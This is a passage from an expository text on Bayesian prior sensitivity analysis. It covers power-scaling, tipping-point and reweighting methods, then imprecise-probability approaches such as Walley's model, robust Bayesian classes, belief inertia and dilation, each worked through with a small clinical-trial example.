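The uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so its row in the table shows no sensitivity and would show none however few patients there were. The prior can still affect the estimate. After the ten successful valve tests, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior nearly halved the expected failure rate. Scaling misses this effect because raising the uniform prior to a power never produces the Jeffreys prior. It also misses the influence of a prior uniform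 in climate sensitivity, because it changes neither that prior's height nor its cut-off.

The result of power-scaling also depends on the scale on which the analyst writes the model. A uniform prior on a recovery rate θ stays flat when raised to any power α, so power-scaling finds no sensitivity. On the log-odds scale, the same prior has a density proportional to θ(1 − θ), and raising this to the power α and converting back gives Beta(α, α). The posterior mean is then 26.9 per cent at α = 0.5, which is the Jeffreys prior, and 31.3 per cent at α = 2. Power-scaling therefore finds some sensitivity on the log-odds scale, even though the beliefs and the data are the same.

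Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not affect flat priors, and they replaced these with proper priors before checking the body-fat model. They also stress that the method makes only small changes of a particular kind and cannot, for example, shift a prior without changing its shape. In a study of 50 children with ear infections, a poor prior for the variation between children triggered a warning for that variation but not for the treatment effects. Comparing the posteriors under several priors showed that the estimates of the treatment effects had changed as well. Analysts who use a flat prior or are drawing an important conclusion should therefore still try some substantially different priors.

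### Tipping points

One can look for the prior at which the conclusion flips, rather than asking how much a few alternative priors change the result. If we start with the uniform prior for the twelve patients and add imaginary patients who recovered, one at a time, the probability that the recovery rate is below 40 per cent falls from 83 per cent to 72, 60 and then 47. The first imaginary recovery brings it below the doctors' threshold of 80 per cent. Many people could reasonably hold a prior one recovery more hopeful than the uniform, so the decision to drop the treatment is fragile.

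The tipping point depends on the direction in which the prior is varied, so a search in one direction can miss a closer tipping point in another. A prior worth five imaginary patients, two of whom recovered, also brings the probability just below the threshold, to 79 per cent. The analyst must therefore report how many imaginary patients the prior must be worth to change the conclusion, and how many of them recovered. Someone who knows the disease must then judge whether such a prior is believable.

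In *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025) apply tipping-point analysis to borrowing from outside data. They simulated a lymphoma trial with 280 treated patients, 140 controls and 100 further controls from an outside source. One number in the prior, s, governs how much the two control groups' death rates may differ, and smaller values mean more borrowing. They lowered s from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the 95 per cent credible interval excluded the possibility that the treatment has no benefit. This happened at about 0.25, a value that assumes the two groups' death rates probably differ by less than a fifth. The conclusion that the treatment helps therefore depends on assuming that the outside patients are this similar to the trial's controls.

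Refitting the model for all 91 values of s took 202 minutes and put the tipping point at 0.25. Fitting it once and reweighting the draws took one minute and put it at 0.26. In a second example, a combined analysis of several studies, reweighting cut the time for 54 priors from 296 minutes to 9.

Reweighting works only if the original draws cover the values that the new prior favours. If an analyst takes 4,000 draws from the posterior under the uniform prior for the twelve patients and reweights them to imitate the favourable prior, the result is about as precise as 470 independent draws, which is usable. Reweighting in the opposite direction fails because few draws under the favourable prior fall at low recovery rates, and those few get such large weights that the weights have infinite variance. Ohigashi and Sugasawa therefore started from the widest of their priors in the lymphoma example.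 The effective number of draws fell from 80,000 under that prior to 20,000 under the narrowest, which was still plenty.

Reweighting the posterior draws does not by itself give a Bayes factor. Bartoš and colleagues solve this problem with one additional fit, in which they treat the prior's width τ as unknown and give it a uniform prior over the range of interest. The posterior density of each width is then proportional to the probability of the data under that width, so

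BF(τ) = BF(τ₀) × p(τ | y) / p(τ₀ | y),

where BF is the Bayes factor in favour of an effect and τ₀ is one width for which the analyst has computed it directly. In the weight trial, the posterior density at 6 kg would be about ten times as high as at 60 kg, which reproduces the tenfold difference between the two Bayes factors. The analyst gets the whole curve, including the width at which the evidence changes sides, for little more than the cost of two ordinary fits. With more than a few such settings at once, estimating the density becomes difficult.

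### How often researchers check

Most published Bayesian studies have not reported such checks. Depaoli and colleagues cite a systematic review of psychology in which only 16.2 per cent of applied papers over 25 years reported a sensitivity analysis. Some researchers may have checked without reporting it, and the review covers a single field and predates most of the fast methods. Still, the share is low, given that many experts say every Bayesian analysis should include this step. Smid and Winter warn that default priors can act as strong ones in small samples, which suggests that many of the unchecked results needed a sensitivity analysis.

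Published guidelines ask for these checks. Bartoš and colleagues list four from 2015 to 2021 that emphasise them, including a checklist by Depaoli and Rens van de Schoot. The FDA's draft guidance also expects companies to try other priors. Kallioinen and colleagues attribute the neglect of these checks to a lack of methods that fit easily into researchers' existing work. Their software, priorsense, runs on models fitted with Stan, while Penn's software covers simple models before any fitting. Convenience will probably help, but it could also lead researchers to report whichever check their software runs automatically, which might give a sensitivity of zero for a flat prior.

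Smid and Winter add some possible signs of a bad prior that require no extra analysis to check: spikes in the plotted draws, a range that includes impossible values, or a posterior much wider or narrower than expected from the prior and the data. Checking for these signs would have revealed the problem with the default variance priors in the burn-survivor simulation, but not with the favourable prior for the twelve patients, because the posterior there is smooth and covers only possible values.

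### Interpreting the results

A result that depends on the prior can still be right. If earlier trials of the same drug really did cure 8 patients in 10, the favourable prior's 17 per cent may be a better guide than the uniform prior's 83. The disagreement shows that twelve patients are too few to settle the matter and that the evidence for that 80 per cent needs checking. Depaoli and colleagues likewise consider it informative, not bad, to find that a result depends on the theory behind the prior, and they ask researchers to describe the dependence in the paper's discussion as well as its results.

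Stability also proves little if the priors are alike. An analyst who compared only the uniform and Jeffreys priors would find probabilities of 83 and 86 per cent and might call the conclusion robust. But these priors were almost certain to agree, because both have a mean of one half and the weight of at most two patients. An analyst can also make any conclusion look fragile by including an absurd prior such as Beta(800, 200), under which the probability of a recovery rate below 40 per cent is practically zero. Calculating bounds over a whole class of priors avoids picking alternatives one by one, but someone still has to decide which priors belong in the class.

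Analysts who run these checks may be tempted to change the prior until the warnings stop. This uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. In an extreme case, an analyst might take the posterior from the uniform prior, Beta(4, 10), and use it as the prior for the same twelve patients. The new posterior is Beta(7, 19), and the probability of a rate below 40 per cent rises from 83 to 93 per cent with no new patients. Milder adjustments have less effect, but readers cannot correct for them unless the analyst reports them. Smid and Winter mention using half the data to set the prior and the other half for the analysis, but they note that this is seldom practical in small samples. Depaoli and colleagues want researchers to keep the original prior and make any improvements only when analysing the next data set. They compare changing the prior to inventing a hypothesis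 after seeing the results.

That rule seems too strict for plain mistakes. In the body-fat example, nobody had intended the prior for wrist size to be narrow, and keeping it would have preserved an error. Kallioinen and colleagues think it reasonable to correct a default prior that is accidentally strong, but say it may be wrong to alter a prior that expresses real knowledge just because the data disagree with it. In either case, reporting the results under both priors lets readers see what the change did.

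There is no standard remedy when a deliberately chosen prior conflicts with the data. Evans and Moshonov find it hard to justify a simple adjustment that removes the conflict on scientific grounds, and prefer to collect more data where possible. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) notes that the conflict may need no remedy if there are enough data to swamp the prior. It also describes preparing a sequence of priors in advance and moving along it until the conflict disappears. The data still influence which prior the analyst uses, but because the rule is fixed beforehand, anyone can simulate how often it leads to a wrong decision.

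## Using a set of priors instead of one

A sensitivity analysis usually has one main prior and several alternatives that test it. Some statisticians and philosophers would drop the main prior. They argue that scarce evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with each prior in a set and report the range of answers. They call this approach imprecise probability.

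In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Elga nevertheless defends exact probabilities against philosophers such as James Joyce, who considers imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

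Joyce also argues that a single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Under the uniform prior, the probability of heads is one half both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for a coin that has landed heads 100 times in 200. A defender of single priors can answer that the difference appears when more data arrive. One more head raises the probability from 50 to 67 per cent for the untested coin, but only to 50.2 per cent for the tested one. This answer works for learning, but it doesn't explain why someone might prefer to bet on the tested coin.

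Daniel Ellsberg described such preferences in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more probable than red. No single prior fits both choices. A set of priors can give red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and someone who avoids unknown odds will then make both choices. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) records a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers a bet has an advantage. A single prior can accommodate that suspicion, so the experiment doesn't settle whether rational people need sets.

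### Walley's model for a proportion

Applying Bayes' theorem to each prior in the set gives a set of posteriors. The lower posterior probability of an event is the smallest probability that any of these posteriors gives it, and the upper posterior probability is the largest. Lower and upper posterior means are defined in the same way.

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a simple set for an unknown proportion. It contains every prior of the form

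Beta(st, s(1 − t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1.

All these priors have the same prior sample size, s, but their means, t, cover the whole range. After r recoveries among n patients, the posterior mean is (r + st)/(n + s), so its lower and upper values are

r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, three recoveries in twelve give a range from 3/14 to 5/14, or 0.214 to 0.357. With 300 recoveries in 1,200, the range runs from 0.2496 to 0.2512 and is less than 0.002 wide. Before any data are collected, the range runs from 0 to 1, whereas the principle of indifference gives one half.

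Walley wanted conclusions that do not depend on how the analyst lists the possible outcomes. Suppose an analyst draws three blue marbles, two green and one red from a bag. A uniform prior puts the probability that the next marble is red at 25 per cent if the categories are "red" and "other", but at 20 per cent if they are "red", "blue", "green" and "other". Walley's model, which extends to any number of categories, gives a range of 12.5 to 37.5 per cent under either list when s = 2.

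The range still depends on s. Its width is s/(n + s), so s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision (Bernard 2006, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*). The table shows how much the choice of s matters for the twelve patients.

| s | Posterior mean, 3 of 12 | Posterior mean, 300 of 1,200 | Probability of a rate below 40%, 3 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1–30.8% | 24.98–25.06% | 77–92% |
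| 2 | 21.4–35.7% | 24.96–25.12% | 65–94% |
| 20 | 9.4–71.9% | 24.6–26.2% | Below 1% to above 99% |

As s approaches zero, the range shrinks to the observed 25 per cent, which is the estimate under the Haldane prior. Bernard considers this too precise, because a single recovery would then make the next one seem certain. As s grows without limit, the data lose all influence on the range.

Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2, partly because s = 1 reproduces conventional results. In one of his examples, an experiment to test whether a success rate exceeds one half gives eight successes in ten trials. The P-value ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 per cent, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether the calculation includes results exactly as extreme as the observed one. With s = 1, the posterior probability that the rate is one half or less has exactly the same range. For the twelve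 patients, the lowest and highest limits of the 95 per cent credible intervals are about 5 and 57 per cent, the same as the limits of the conventional confidence interval.

This agreement is a good reason to use s = 1 as a convention, but it does not make the range a summary of reasonable opinion. The sceptic's estimate of 15.6 per cent and the favourable prior's 50 per cent both lie outside the ranges for s = 1 and s = 2. The choice of s also matters when an event has never happened. After ten successful valve tests, the expected failure rate runs from 0 to 9 per cent with s = 1 and from 0 to 17 per cent with s = 2, so an engineer who plans for the upper value would expect nearly twice as many failures with s = 2.

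### Bounds around a chosen prior

Robust Bayesian analysis also uses sets, but it usually builds them around a prior that the analyst has already chosen. In the contaminated class, a share ε of the prior may be anything at all:

(1 − ε)π + εq,

where π is the chosen prior and q can be any distribution. If ε is 0.1, the analyst trusts 90 per cent of the prior and leaves the rest open.

Under the uniform prior, the probability of a recovery rate below 40 per cent is 83 per cent, just above the doctors' 80 per cent threshold for dropping the treatment. To find the lowest probability in the class, put all of q on the single rate that best explains the data without being below 40 per cent. That rate is 40 per cent itself, where the likelihood is 0.142. The probability of the data under the uniform prior is 1/13, or 0.077, so the lower bound is

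(0.9 × 0.077 × 0.83)/(0.9 × 0.077 + 0.1 × 0.142) = 0.69.

The upper bound of 88 per cent comes from putting q on the observed rate of 25 per cent. When the calculation is repeated for other values of ε, the lower bound drops below 80 per cent once ε exceeds about 0.02, so the decision to drop the treatment is safe only if the doctors trust nearly 98 per cent of their prior.

Lorraine DeRobertis and John Hartigan introduced the density-ratio class in 1981. It contains every prior p for which

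[p(θ₁)/p(θ₂)] / [π(θ₁)/π(θ₂)] ≤ k

for all pairs of values θ₁ and θ₂. If the chosen prior makes two values equally plausible and k is 2, a prior in the class can make one of them at most twice as plausible as the other. The posterior odds of any event then change by at most a factor of k. For the twelve patients, the odds of a rate below 40 per cent are 4.9 to 1 under the uniform prior, so with k = 2 the probability lies between 71 and 91 per cent.

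The density-ratio class is easy to compute with, but it leaves out many reasonable priors. Kass and Wasserman point out that a class built around a normal prior doesn't contain the same curve shifted left or right, however large k is, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tails. Likewise, a class built around the uniform prior for a recovery rate contains no other beta prior, because the others rise to infinity or fall to zero at one or both ends.

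### Improper priors

These bounds are especially hard to use when the starting prior is improper. Take the earlier measurement of 4 for an unknown θ, with a standard error of 1. The analyst can approximate a flat prior with a uniform prior from −K to K, contaminate it with ε = 0.1, and let K grow. The wider the uniform part, the lower the probability density it gives to the observed measurement. If q puts all its probability on θ = 14, the measurement is ten standard errors away, and q gives it a density of only about 10⁻²². But once K is far above 10²³, the uniform part gives it a much lower density still, so nearly all the posterior probability moves to 14. The same would happen with any other number in place of 14. In the limit, the lower and upper posterior means are therefore minus and plus infinity, however small ε is.

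The density-ratio class does give finite bounds here. With k = 2, the probability that θ is below 4 runs from 1/3 to 2/3. According to Kass and Wasserman, Wasserman showed in 1995 that, under certain regularity conditions, any class that gives finite bounds for an improper prior lies inside some density-ratio class. Kass and Wasserman consider density-ratio classes unrealistically small, so they concluded in 1996 that the existing formal methods could not be applied directly to improper default priors. An analyst who uses a flat prior can still compare it with a few specific alternatives, but cannot expect useful bounds over a large class.

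### Learning from total ignorance

If an analyst tries to assume nothing by including every possible prior in the set, data will never narrow the resulting range of probabilities. Suppose the recovery rate is either 25 or 50 per cent, and the prior probability that it is 50 per cent ranges from 0 to 1. No data can change a prior probability of 0 or 1, and every value in between is the posterior probability for some prior, so the range remains 0 to 1 however many patients the doctors treat. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

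Walley accepted the result. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state, so a model of it should not be expected to help with practical problems. But data can still narrow the range given by a set of priors that is close to complete ignorance. If the prior probability of the 25 per cent rate lies between 1 and 99 per cent, the posterior probability after twelve patients still ranges from 5 to 99.8 per cent. After 15 recoveries in 60 patients, the lower value is 96 per cent. Data can narrow the range in Walley's own model because it fixes s, which excludes very firm opinions such as Beta(800, 200).

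Leaving out priors like Beta(800, 200) is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with one of the main arguments for using sets. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes the view that the set should include every opinion compatible with the evidence. Before the trial, there may be no evidence against Beta(800, 200), so excluding it requires the kind of judgement the set was supposed to avoid. Vallinder thinks belief inertia is quite a general problem, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of sets escapes it.

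Another proposal is to discard priors that fit the data very badly. Beta(800, 200) gives three recoveries in twelve a probability of 0.006 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent under the uniform prior, so most cut-offs would remove it. A cut-off of 1 per cent would also remove the favourable prior, which gives the same result a probability of 0.4 per cent, and somebody has to decide whether that prior should be excluded.

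### Ranges that widen with evidence

New evidence can also make a range wider, which statisticians call dilation. Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference, gives an example with a fair coin. You know nothing about some claim X. A friend who knows whether it is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side, and covers the original markings. The coin lands with "X" facing up. If X is true, the coin has landed heads, and if X is false, it has landed tails. Therefore

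p(heads | "X" is up) = p(X).

Before the toss, every prior in your set gave heads a probability of one half. Now that "X" has landed up, the range for heads is the same as your range for X, 0 to 1. It would also have been 0 to 1 if "not X" had landed up.

White finds this absurd, because a statement you know nothing about should not affect your opinion of a fair coin. The example also seems to violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your present probabilities to match what you expect your future ones to be. If you know that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, the principle requires it to be 0 to 1 already.

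Joyce replies that the side facing up is irrelevant only to someone who gives X a probability of exactly one half. Someone who gives X 90 per cent will give heads 90 per cent if "X" lands up and 10 per cent if "not X" does. These average to one half, so each prior in the set obeys the Reflection Principle. The two results also leave you in different states of belief, even though the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 after either one. The priors that make heads more likely than tails after one result make it less likely after the other, which the range alone doesn't show.

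Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with that principle. Defenders of sets would then have to reject the principle or accept a precise probability for White's coin. Joyce's reply explains why the range widens, but dilation still weakens the claim that a narrow range reflects plenty of evidence, because the range for heads was narrowest before you saw the coin land. Dilation also undermines I. J. Good's result that, roughly, free information has positive expected value. Before the toss you would pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 on heads, but after seeing the coin you might have no clear reason to buy it.

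In Walley's model, this does not happen to the range of estimates for the next patient's chance of recovery. The width of that range, s/(n + s), shrinks with every patient, whatever the result.

### Acting on a range

With s = 2, the probability that the recovery rate is below 40 per cent runs from 65 to 94 per cent. The doctors' threshold of 80 per cent lies inside this range, so they would drop the treatment under some priors in the set and keep it under others. If they require the lower value to reach 80 per cent, they keep the treatment, and if the upper value is enough, they drop it. They could also respond to the disagreement by collecting more data. After 12 recoveries in 48 patients, the range would be 96 to 99 per cent, and they would drop the treatment under every prior in the set. But if they have to decide after twelve patients, they need a further rule.

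Elga's main objection is that such rules can allow people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, while bet B wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. If your probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −£10 to £15, so the rules seem to permit refusing each one. But accepting both earns £5 however the coin lands. Someone with a single probability p for heads would never refuse both, because A has a positive expected value, 15 − 25p, whenever p is below 0.6, and B has a positive expected value, 25p − 10, whenever p is above 0.4.

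Elga argued that no rule for acting on sets of priors could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers then pointed to one that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rule has counterintuitive consequences in other problems. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both. Their position is easier to accept when you don't know that the second bet is coming. If you know about both in advance, you can see without any probabilities that taking both guarantees a profit, and a good rule should tell you to do so.

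Berger finds the foundational arguments for robust Bayesian analysis compelling, but wrote in 2004 that it had not caught on, mainly for technical reasons. Sets of priors that are easy to work with tend to give ranges too wide to be useful, and removing the unreasonable priors makes the computation hard. In the contaminated class for the twelve patients, for example, the lower bound of 69 per cent requires a tenth of the prior probability to sit on a recovery rate of exactly 40 per cent, which no doctor is likely to believe. If that tenth followed the favourable prior instead, the probability of a rate below 40 per cent would stay at 83 per cent.

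Defenders of sets of priors can reply that a wide range may be accurate. Walley's range of 65 to 94 per cent contains no such artificial spike, yet it still includes values that support each decision. Narrowing that range would require further assumptions about the treatment or data from more patients.
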